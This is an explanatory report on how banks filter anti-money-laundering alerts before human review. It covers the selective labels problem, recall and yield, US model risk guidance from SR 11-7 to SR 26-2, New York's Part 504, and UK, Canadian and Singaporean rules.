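# When AI decides which cases reach human reviewers: lessons from bank model risk governance

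## How banks filter alerts before people review them

Banks monitor the payments that pass through their accounts for signs of money laundering, fraud and terrorist financing. A large bank handles too many payments for its staff to read, so it relies mostly on software, which compares payments with rules or statistical models and raises an alert when something looks unusual. At some banks, more software, called a triage layer, then ranks the alerts and selects which ones an investigator will see. Many of the low-ranked alerts never reach a person.

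As a result, investigators learn which of the alerts they receive were worth their time, but nobody learns this about the rest unless someone deliberately checks them. For more than two decades, US supervisors have pressed banks to make these checks. This is part of the supervisors' work on model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The same problem arises wherever software chooses what people review, whether the items are mammograms or the logs of an AI company's own models.

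### The duty to report

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 is the main US law against money laundering. It requires banks to send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. This duty mainly covers transactions that total $5,000 or more where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation.

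Bank examiners work from a manual by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the regulators' joint body. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* says that a bank need not prove a crime, which is the job of law enforcement. The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period begins when the bank has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious, or has reason to suspect it on other grounds. A software alert alone does not start the period, so an alert that nobody opens will usually never lead to a filing deadline. The manual also says that no bank can catch every illicit transaction, and it tells examiners to focus mainly on the quality of the bank's process.

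### One payment, from deposit to report

Suppose a small furniture shop deposits $9,500 in cash, its fourth cash deposit of about that size in two weeks. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and people with cash to hide often split it into smaller sums to stay under that limit, which is called structuring. The shop may be structuring its deposits, or it may just have had good sales.

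The deposit first has to get into the monitoring system through a data feed from the bank's ledgers. If the feed leaves out this branch or this type of payment, the deposit is never checked, and no later stage can detect that it was missed.

Next come the detection rules. The FFIEC manual happens to describe a rule that would lose the shop's deposit: a structuring filter that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day. A better rule adds up deposits over a fortnight. Suppose the bank has one, and it raises an alert. (A teller who found the deposits odd could have raised one too.)

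Next, the triage layer scores the alert. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described a real system of this kind, used by Bank of America and its brokerage Merrill Lynch, in a settled enforcement order, *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026). Software grouped related alerts, gave each group a risk score and opened a case for human investigation only if the score was 20 or more. Further related alerts could raise a lower score, but alerts "retired" after 13 months without any investigation. In that system, the alert on the shop's deposits, with a score of 14, would have retired uninvestigated unless the shop's other activity raised the score to at least 20.

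Some banks have no such layer. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) describes current practice as overwhelmingly manual, with an analyst reviewing every alert the rules produce. Where banks work this way, the detection rules are the only filter before human review.

People can also drop an alert that reaches them. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) gives the analyst three choices: accept an innocent explanation, keep watching the customer, or escalate the alert into a case. If the alert is escalated, an investigator goes through the customer's history, and a senior employee or a committee decides whether to file. Any of them may be wrong about the furniture shop, but somebody has looked, and there is usually a note of the reasons. Such notes may become rarer, because FinCEN clarified in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file.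 Court (2026) welcomed this guidance in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, writing on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks.

### Why banks filter at all

The volumes are large, though the public figures count reports, not alerts. US institutions filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2025, including 2.19 million from banks, savings associations and credit unions, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026) puts the real volume about 20% higher, because the published trend leaves out follow-up and corrected reports.

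Institutions handle many more alerts than cases, and more cases than reports. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice on the paperwork burden of SARs, estimated that institutions reviewed about 5.6 million cases in 2019 to produce 2.3 million original reports. The estimate is based on a survey of 13 banks, which filed reports on 42% of their cases on average. FinCEN did not estimate the cost of the alert stages because it lacked the data.

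Only industry estimates are available for alerts. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cites estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false alarms, so fewer than one in twenty leads to a genuine finding. At that rate, 2.19 million reports would imply more than 40 million alerts a year at US banks and credit unions. This figure is rough because one report can draw on several alerts, some reports begin with an employee rather than software, and the 95% is itself an estimate. Narrow detectors can do far better. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which covers a system for finding money mules (people whose accounts pass on criminal money), 61% of the alerts from the old rules proved productive.

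Rules produce so many false alarms partly because banks have good reason to set them broadly. Butler notes that no institution has ever faced serious consequences for filing too many reports, while enforcement cases are consistently about missing or late ones. But every alert takes staff time, and the industry and FinCEN disagree about how much. SIFMA's *Reports by Financial Institutions of Suspicious Transactions and FinCEN Form 111* (2024), a joint letter from five trade associations, gives a figure of 21.41 hours of work per SAR, based on a survey of 15 banks, while FinCEN's figure is 1.98 hours. FinCEN doubted that the 15 banks were typical, but its own figure excludes the time spent reviewing alerts.

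Without a designed filter, reviewers may still not see every alert. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which rules alone generate about 533,000 alerts a day. Clearing them would take nearly 30,000 analysts, assuming, as the paper does, 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. A real team would pick alerts more or less arbitrarily, which the paper notes also biases the selection, whereas a designed filter follows a rule that someone can test.

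### What the words mean, in 1,000 alerts

An invented example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A bank's rules raise 1,000 alerts. The triage layer scores them and sends investigators those that reach the threshold, the minimum score for review. The example assumes that investigators make no mistakes and that an all-knowing observer can fill in the results for the alerts they never see.

| | Deserved a report | Did not | Total |
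|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to investigators | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Filtered out | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The ten deserving alerts in the second row are misses, or false negatives. Recall is the share of deserving alerts that the filter passes on, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. SAR yield is the share of reviewed alerts that lead to a report, here 40 out of 200, or 20%.

People are tempted to manage by yield because it is much easier to measure than recall, but raising yield can lower recall. If the bank raises the threshold so that only 100 alerts pass, 30 of them deserving, yield rises to 30% while recall falls to 60%. Investigators would notice the higher share of deserving alerts in their queue, but they would not see the ten additional deserving alerts that the filter held back.

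The money-mule system shows how little a good yield proves about how many cases a system misses. When a new model replaced the rules, yield rose from 61% to 89% and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so productive alerts increased from about 129 a month to about 269. If the two systems watched comparable activity, the old rules had been missing at least half of the cases there were to find, even though most banks would consider a 61% yield high.

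US supervisors expect banks to validate their models, which means checking whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. Two techniques directly address the second row of the table. In below-threshold testing, people review a sample of the alerts that the filter would have discarded. In this example, they would find about one deserving alert in every 80. The bank can also run a second model, called a challenger model, on the same data as the one in use to see where the two disagree.

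The table starts from alerts, so even a recall of 100% would say nothing about payments that never raised one.

### Labels only for what people saw

Without the all-knowing observer, the bank's records contain only the 40, the 160 and the 800 as a single total, so the bank can't tell how many cases it missed. Recall could be anywhere from 100%, if none of the 800 deserved a report, to under 5% (40 out of 840), if all of them did. The lower figure is implausible, but the bank would need knowledge from outside these records to rule it out.

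Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study also determines which outcomes people can observe. Similarly, a lender never learns which of the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

The problem gets worse when the bank trains a new model on its records. If the bank uses only the 200 reviewed alerts, the model learns to tell apart alerts that already looked risky and has little information about the others. If the bank instead treats the 800 unreviewed alerts as innocent, the ten misses are labeled harmless in both the training data and the test data. When a new model correctly flags one of the ten, the test counts it as a false alarm, so a model that repeats the old filter's errors scores better than one that corrects them. The model the bank puts into use then determines which alerts are reviewed and labeled the next year.

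Training models on investigation outcomes is common. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of Norwegian insurance claims, a claim counted as laundering only if an investigation had ended in a report to the authorities. These labels are unreliable. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), a report is not proof of laundering, institutions rarely learn of later convictions, and an investigator who wrongly closes a case creates a false negative.

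With other kinds of financial crime, a bank learns of some cases its filters missed because the victims complain, as the owner of a stolen card does. Money laundering has no direct victims, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) observes, so it can stay hidden longer. Banks learn of some missed laundering through a subpoena, a tip or another bank, but these cases are not a representative sample of everything the filters missed, because someone else was already looking for them.

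### Four ways to miss a reviewer

An item can fail to reach a person for four different reasons, and a check that catches one may be blind to another.

Some of a bank's activity may never enter its monitoring system. The share that does is the system's coverage. In its civil complaint *The United States Department of the Treasury vs. U.S. Bank National Association* (2018), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that from 2009 to 2014 the bank let non-customers send Western Union transfers from its branches, and that its monitoring software never received those transfers.

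A triage layer is meant to discard alerts that score below a threshold, and most of those it discards are harmless. But according to the SEC, Merrill Lynch's own samples showed that some groups scoring under 20 points would lead to reports, and the firm did not change the threshold until December 2023.

A cap or an exemption may suppress an alert. A cap limits the number of alerts per month, so whether an account gets reviewed depends on how many other accounts scored higher. According to the complaint, U.S. Bank had such caps. It also prevented certain detection rules from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, whatever the score and even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report.

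Software may also close an alert automatically. Unlike a low score, this leaves an alert marked "closed," just as a human review would. Unless the log records who or what closed the alert, a later model may be trained on the automatic closure as if an investigator had made the decision.

Below-threshold testing checks cases with low scores. It can also check capped alerts if the bank has kept their scores. To check auto-closing, people have to reopen closed alerts. A gap in coverage leaves no alerts to sample, so the bank can find it only by comparing the payments in its ledgers with those that reached the monitoring system.

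## What US supervisors ask of such models

*Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), is an early landmark in federal guidance on bank models. Its examples were models for credit scoring, trading and interest rates, not money laundering. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had seen several cases of bankers acting on wrong prices or wrong estimates of risk. It recommended three checks that survive in some form in every later text: an independent review of the model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of the model's predictions with what happened afterwards. It also wanted auditors to confirm that the data going into a model agreed with the bank's general ledger, the same check that exposes a gap in coverage. The OCC warned that using unvalidated models to manage risk was "potentially an unsafe and unsound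 practice," and supervisors can act against a bank for unsafe or unsound practices.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC replaced the bulletin with a longer text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's number for the letter. The guidance went beyond validation to cover how banks build, use, document and govern their models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

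Banks then asked whether the guidance applied to their anti-money-laundering software. The three agencies answered in SR 21-8, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced both the earlier guidance and this statement with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

### SR 26-2 applied to an alert score

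The body of SR 26-2 does not mention alerts or money laundering, so a bank has to work out for itself how the guidance applies to them. In the earlier example, the bank's triage layer scores 1,000 alerts, passes 200 to investigators and holds back 800, ten of which should have led to a report.

The bank first decides how much the model matters, which the agencies call materiality. This depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, meaning how much its output affects business decisions. A bank can measure exposure by the size of a loan portfolio, for example. For an alert score, the share of alerts that nobody will read, here 80%, is more informative than a sum of money, since suspicious payments may be small. Either exposure or purpose can make a model material, and the agencies regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others. A score that decides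 which alerts a bank investigates under the Bank Secrecy Act is therefore probably material because of its purpose alone, and should get the "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight" that SR 26-2 reserves for material models.

Validators then examine the model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions, judgment calls and choice of data. For an alert score, much depends on what the developers trained it to predict, because a model that predicts whether an investigator will open a case may rank alerts quite differently from one that predicts whether the bank will file a report. A validator would also ask whether the developers counted old, unreviewed alerts as false alarms. There should be a record of who chose the threshold and on what evidence. The inner workings of a machine-learned score may be hard to assess on theoretical grounds, and the agencies note that interpretability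 measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

Outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with real-world results, is much harder for an alert score than for a lending model. A lender can wait a year and count the defaults among the loans it made, but this bank has results only for the 200 alerts its investigators read. SR 26-2 lets the bank choose a method based on the model's objectives and the available data, and does not mention reviewing a sample of what a model discards. In the 2011 text, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted senior managers "fully informed" of a model's limitations when a lack of data prevented back-testing (checking forecasts against later results). SR 26-2 has similar advice only for models that a bank uses before finishing validation.

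Once the model is running, the bank monitors whether it still performs as expected as products, customers and markets change. Suppose the bank begins offering instant payments to shops. The model was built without data on these payments and may rank all the resulting alerts low. Investigators would not notice, because their queue would look as good as before. To find the problem, the bank would have to look beyond the queue, for instance at how scores are distributed for each product or how many alerts come from each data feed.

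SR 11-7 also advised banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output, and to treat a high rate as a sign that the model may need rework. SR 26-2 drops this advice. In a triage system, an investigator who pulls up a low-scored alert and finds something has identified a case the model missed, with almost no extra work. But few such overrides will occur if investigators can't see the low-scored alerts.

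### Who gets to object

Effective challenge is the principle behind these checks. In 2011 the agencies defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed, and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. Under SR 26-2, which keeps the idea in slightly different words, challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to bring about changes.

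According to the 2011 guidance, the users of a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Investigators with a backlog benefit from an alert filter that shortens their queue, so they may complain about false alarms but not about misses. The challenge has to come from someone who can sample alerts from below the threshold and whose performance rating doesn't depend on clearing the queue.

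That person also needs influence, because lowering a threshold means more work and perhaps more staff. Evidence from Merrill Lynch's own samples was not enough to make the firm change its threshold promptly.

A challenger also has to know that the filter exists. Banks keep a model inventory for this purpose, which SR 26-2 describes as common industry practice and leaves largely to each bank. SR 11-7 was more specific and called for the inventory to list each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, responsible staff, and dates of last update and validation, with a separate entry for any variant that needed its own validation. For an alert score, useful entries would include the rules that feed it, the current threshold and the date of the last change. Otherwise, an engineer might change the threshold in a settings file without any validator knowing.

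Many banks buy this software. Under SR 26-2 they should still validate it, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret, and should keep monitoring its accuracy. A vendor may have trained its score on the customers of much larger banks, and good results there would be weak evidence that it works for a rural lender. The buyer can run the score on its own past alerts and compare the results with its own investigations, although these cover only the alerts that reached a reviewer. In 2000 the OCC called it a common misconception that vendor models need no checking because they have "met the market test," and reported that banks that did check often found material errors. The 2021 statement also cautioned about independence where a bank outsources several functions to one supplier, so a company that sells a bank its alert score is a poor choice to validate it.

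### What changed in April 2026

Anyone who had worked under SR 11-7 would recognize the parts of SR 26-2. The larger changes are to which tools and banks the guidance covers, and to what happens if a bank ignores it.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory are out |
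| Artificial intelligence | No separate treatment | Covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic; excludes the rest |
| Banks | All supervised banks, with less expected of simpler ones | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as suits the model |
| Harm from models | "Adverse consequences," including to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
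| A bank that does not follow it | Falls short of "supervisory expectations" | Faces no supervisory criticism for that |

Supervisory criticism here means the findings that examiners send a bank to fix. The FDIC's wording is a little more guarded than the other two agencies'. Its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) rules out criticism for non-compliance "alone", so examiners could still raise it alongside another failing. Under a footnote in SR 26-2, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

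The backstop matters more for alert filters than for most models. A bank whose alert filter discards suspicious activity may fail to file reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires, whereas a bank whose model misprices a bond loses money but may break no law. The change in legal force is smaller than the table may suggest, since the agencies had already acknowledged in 2021 that model guidance "does not have the force and effect of law." The 2026 text removes the prospect of an examiner writing up a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

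The narrower definition of harm, however, could lead a bank to underestimate a model's risk. A missed launderer costs the bank money only if an authority finds out, so a bank that counted only likely financial losses could rate a filter that misses launderers as low-risk. The purpose test in SR 26-2 should prevent this if the bank applies it.

### A dollar rule, a score and an agent

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets handles alerts in three stages. A rule raises an alert whenever an account receives more than $50,000 in wires in a day. A machine-learning model scores each alert and passes on the higher-scoring ones. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then reads each remaining alert, looks up the customer's history and either closes the alert or sends it to an investigator.

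SR 26-2 does not cover the dollar rule, because the rule compares a sum with a fixed number and uses no statistical, economic or financial theory. Simple tools that flag payments above a set value were already treated the same way under the 2021 statement. If the bank chose $50,000 because only one customer in a thousand receives that much in a day, it used statistical analysis to design the rule, and the agencies do not explain whether that makes the rule a model.

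The score falls within the guidance. It uses statistical methods to turn data into a numerical estimate, and SR 26-2 expressly applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The bank also has well over $30 billion in assets. At a bank with $5 billion in assets, the same score would usually fall outside the guidance, unless complex models or unusual activities gave the bank significant exposure to model risk.

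The guidance does not cover the agent, though the agent has the most freedom of the three. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving," adding only that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools the guidance leaves out. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that existing expectations about risk still apply and that the exclusion is "not a reprieve." That seems legally right, because the duty to report suspicious activity does not depend on what kind of software closed an alert. An order against Community Federal Savings Bank already deals with the automatic closing of alerts.

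Checking only the stage that the guidance covers can be misleading. Suppose 70 patterns of activity at this bank deserve a report. The rule raises alerts on 50 of them, the score forwards 40 of those, and the agent wrongly closes 8, leaving 32 for investigators. A faultless validation of the score would find a recall of 80%, but the recall of the three stages together is 32 out of 70, or 46%. SR 26-2 advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including the dependencies among models, but two of the three tools here are outside its scope.

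The OCC has since addressed the agent's part of the problem in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on November 4, 2026. The title is the OCC's new term for artificial intelligence in general, following an executive order, and does not imply machines cleverer than people. Under the framework, examiners may judge risk by the possible consequences of a failure, how much agency a bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

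By that standard, an agent that closes alerts unreviewed would probably rank fairly high. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop," who approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop," who watches and can step in. The example bank has neither for closed alerts unless someone watches the closures. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. A wrongly closed alert is such an event, and an agent can perform very well on average while closing the few alerts that mattered. But the framework sets no enforceable standards and does not bind the FDIC or the Federal Reserve.

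### What became of the 2021 statement

In the rescinded statement, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that prudent risk management for automated monitoring systems included periodically "reviewing and testing the filtering criteria and thresholds" to make sure they still worked. It also included independent validation of the system's methods and effectiveness, to ensure that it was detecting potentially suspicious activity. The advice applied whether a bank called its system a model, a tool or an application, so it covered rules based only on dollar amounts as well as scores. The statement applied to all Federal Reserve-supervised institutions subject to the Bank Secrecy Act, whatever their size.

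The agencies had also recognized that anti-money-laundering models are unusual. They wrote that most put "coverage over efficiency," meaning that they catch more suspicious activity but produce more alerts. (Coverage in this sense is closer to recall than to which payments enter the system.) A bank might therefore reasonably accept more false alarms. The agencies also noted that banks may lack information about outcomes, so the usual performance tests may not work. The statement mostly gave banks latitude and created no new expectations, but a validator inside a bank could cite it when asking for a threshold test.

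SR 26-2 formally replaced the statement but did not carry over its content. It has general passages on testing and outcomes but nothing on filtering criteria, alert thresholds or the preference for catching more. Small banks with simple rule-based systems lost the most, because the new guidance generally covers neither banks of their size nor software of that kind. The FFIEC manual that examiners use still stands. It is not among the four rescinded documents listed in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. Banks must also still run a reasonably designed compliance program. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* (2021), a legal commentary, argued that a regulator could easily find that untested monitoring software falls short of that requirement. That argument rests on the law, so the statement's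 replacement does not affect it. New York State also has its own binding rule.

### A proposed rule and a promised consultation

The law may change as well. In April 2026 FinCEN, together with the OCC, the FDIC and the credit union supervisor, proposed a new rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programs. The Federal Reserve followed with a matching proposal on July 7. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the proposals would have banks build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments and direct resources to higher-risk customers and activities. Under the Federal Reserve's version, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October.

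If the distinction between isolated and systemic failures becomes law, banks will have to apply it to their filters. One missed alert seems isolated, while a threshold that discards ten reportable alerts in every thousand, month after month, seems systemic. A bank that has never sampled below its threshold can't tell which of these it has, or whether its filter misses anything at all. To show that its failures are isolated, it will need some estimate of how many there are.

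In its April bulletin, the OCC also promised a request for information (a formal call for public comment) "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, "including generative AI and agentic AI." The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. Meanwhile, supervisors had begun asking individual banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Four months later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

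### Is a lighter approach right for alert filters?

The OCC (2026) presented the revision of the 2011 guidance as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" and match examinations to risk. The law firm Davis Polk notes that many considered the old guidance too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. Banks had also lobbied for change. In a comment to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked for an approach to model risk that weighs prudent controls against the benefits of bringing AI into financial services.

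A better argument, specific to anti-money-laundering work, is that applying the guidance mechanically could keep banks from adopting machine learning. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel reported this industry concern in 2021. Delay does harm when the old filter is bad. The new money-mule detector described earlier gave about 140 more productive alerts a month than the old rules, so the bank would have missed roughly 420 of them during a three-month validation. But nobody knows whether a new model is better until it has been validated, and the same three months would be well spent on a model that turned out to be worse. The figures are a stronger reason to validate quickly, perhaps by running both models side by side, than to validate less.

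American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the new approach for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for supervisory criticism, fearing that they would obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026) is less worried about the lack of new rules, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

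Both sides mostly discuss models in general, but alert filters differ from other models in a way that favors the critics. A bank has its own reasons to check a lending model, because bad loans show up in its accounts. A filter that discards too many alerts lowers the bank's costs, and no loss appears until an authority or a journalist finds the missed activity, perhaps years later. Fear of enforcement discourages banks from discarding too much, and SR 26-2 leaves the penalties for missing reports in place. But it removes examiners' means of objecting to an untested threshold before anyone can show that the bank broke the law, which is hard to show because the evidence is usually among the alerts nobody read.

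## Rules in New York and outside the United States

New York's rule on bank monitoring software, known as Part 504, is binding law, unlike the federal guidance. The state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) adopted it on June 30, 2016, and it took effect on January 1, 2017. It applies to banks chartered or licensed under New York banking law, New York branches of foreign banks, money transmitters and check cashers. It does not cover national banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citibank. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule*, a law firm's commentary, NYDFS was the first US regulator to specify in binding regulations what a monitoring program should contain.

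### What Part 504 requires

The rule covers both transaction monitoring, which looks for suspicious activity after payments have gone through, and sanctions filtering, which compares names with the US Treasury's sanctions list to stop prohibited payments. In Justia's copy of the regulation, monitoring must include detection scenarios with thresholds "designed to detect potential money laundering or other suspicious or illegal activities." The institution must document these scenarios and their assumptions, parameters and thresholds. It also needs policies to ensure that staff control, report and audit any changes, so an engineer could not lawfully change a threshold without telling anyone.

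Institutions must test the program "end-to-end" before and after launch. Where relevant, the tests cover data mapping, transaction coding, scenario logic, model validation and the program's output. Institutions must also identify every source of relevant data and make sure the data reach the monitoring system in full, which addresses gaps in coverage. End-to-end testing matters most when filters run one after another, as they do at the example bank, which uses a dollar rule, a score and an AI agent.

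Part 504 covers triage software indirectly, without mentioning it. It requires institutions to have protocols for how staff will investigate alerts, how they decide which alerts lead to a filing or other action, and who is responsible for deciding. A bank whose software closes alerts by itself would therefore have to describe that process and name someone responsible for it.

Sanctions filters are easier to test than monitoring systems. A tester can feed in misspelled names from the sanctions list and count how many the filter catches, because the right answer is known in advance. A monitoring system can't be tested this way on a month of ordinary payments, because nobody has a complete record of which ones it should flag.

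The final rule is looser than the draft NYDFS published in December 2015. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML* (2016) notes that an institution needs the listed features only where they apply to it, and that its monitoring program as a whole must be "reasonably designed" for its purpose. NYDFS also deleted a requirement for "periodic testing." After the launch tests, the rule still requires an "on-going analysis" of whether the scenarios and thresholds remain relevant, but it does not specify how to do this.

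By April 15 each year, the board or senior officers must certify that the program complies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016) explains that they certify that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken "all steps necessary" to confirm compliance. The draft regulation would have given this duty to the chief compliance officer or an equivalent, who could have faced criminal penalties for an incorrect certification. NYDFS removed the explicit reference to criminal penalties, but Greenberg Traurig notes that a false filing could still, in theory, lead to criminal liability.

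A director who has to sign has a personal reason to ask how anyone knows the threshold works. But the form only requires signers to certify compliance to the best of their knowledge, and a director who has never seen a sample of discarded alerts doesn't know what the threshold missed.

### The staffing ban that New York dropped

The 2015 draft would also have barred banks from changing their monitoring and filtering programs in order to file fewer suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the resources to look at every alert. NYDFS's marked-up comparison of the two versions, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, shows the clause and its deletion.

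Many institutions objected to the part about minimizing reports. According to Greenberg Traurig, they complained that it would stop them from using technology to weed out innocent transactions that their systems had flagged. The objection is fair, because a bank that removes a useless detection rule will probably also file fewer unnecessary reports. It applies less to the part about resources, because a bank can remove a useless rule however many investigators it employs. Still, a bank with a backlog that raises its threshold will usually want both to remove useless alerts and to reduce its workload, and an examiner would struggle to prove which motive was decisive. Requiring banks to sample the newly discarded alerts would have avoided the question of motive.

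NYDFS deleted the whole clause and replaced it with a duty to keep records. An institution that has identified areas needing "material improvement, updating or redesign" must document them and its plans to fix them, and let the state's superintendent inspect the documents. This duty applies only after the institution has found a problem, so a bank that never checks activity below its threshold may have nothing to document.

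Other parts of the rule still give some protection against understaffing. Institutions must fund a compliant program and have qualified people responsible for reviewing alerts and deciding what to do about them. Regulators also still penalize understaffing. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* describes actions against Shinhan, a bank whose anti-money-laundering department regulators called chronically understaffed. The understaffing contributed to late reports and a large backlog of alerts, which examiners could see. But if a bank raises its threshold until the queue matches its staff, it will have no backlog, and examiners will need other evidence that it has too few investigators.

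### Supervisors in the UK, Canada and Singapore

Three supervisors abroad have issued guidance on models or AI in general, rather than rules on money-laundering filters. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has revised its guidance on models, *Guideline E-23*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026.

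| | UK (SS1/23) | Canada (revised E-23) | Singapore (AI guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Banks, building societies and some investment firms with approval to use their own models to calculate capital | All federally regulated financial institutions | All financial institutions |
| Is AI covered? | Yes, whatever the technology | Yes, named in the definition of a model | Yes, including generative AI and agents |
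| Independent validation | Expected for all models, with depth depending on risk | Expected, in proportion to risk | Not among the key expectations MAS announced |
| Applies from | May 17, 2024 | May 1, 2027 | October 7, 2027; controls over the AI life cycle from October 7, 2028 |

**United Kingdom.** SS1/23 covers more kinds of software than the current US guidance, SR 26-2, but it applies to a UK bank only if the bank has approval to calculate its capital requirements with its own models. That condition is unrelated to money laundering, so SS1/23 could apply to one bank and not to another that bought the same alert filter from the same vendor. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified in April that banks do not have to meet SS1/23's expectations to get that approval, and that newly approved firms have 12 months to comply.

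For those banks, the definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs. An AI agent that reads an alert and writes a verdict would therefore probably count as a model, whereas SR 26-2 excludes it. A simple dollar rule would not count, but the PRA still expects documented controls over it. If a set of rules is complex and matters to business decisions, the bank should consider treating it like a model.

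The Prudential Regulation Authority also defines harm more broadly than the US agencies now do, including breaking the law and damaging a firm's reputation. It says validators should report separately from the people who build and own the models, and should have access to the board. Developers should also compare a model's output with that of challenger models where feasible.

Two other passages bear on the selective labels problem. The data behind a model should represent the customers and products it will be used on. If they do not, the bank should assess the effect and account for it in the model's risk rating. Validators should also check any proxies developers used for missing data. An alert score trained only on alerts that investigators read does not meet the first standard. Treating unread alerts as innocent is a proxy that validators should question.

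The risk rating could undo some of this. It determines how deeply and how often validators examine a model, and it depends partly on how much the model could affect the bank's solvency and financial performance. A filter that misses launderers may have little effect on either for years. But the rating also depends on how many customers a model affects, and an alert filter may affect all of them.

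**Canada.** In early December 2026, the revised E-23 was not yet in force. The older version applies until May 2027, and only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) describes the new definition of a model as covering all methods that process input data to generate results. Even the dollar rule might fit that description, so Canada may be the only one of the three where every stage of the example bank's filter counts as a model.

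In a letter explaining the revision of *Guideline E-23*, OSFI tells institutions to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. This matters for an alert score that retrains itself on investigators' decisions, because each round of training may look too small to call for a fresh review even if the score ranks alerts quite differently after a year. Institutions must also ensure that models bought from vendors are validated and monitored in proportion to their risk.

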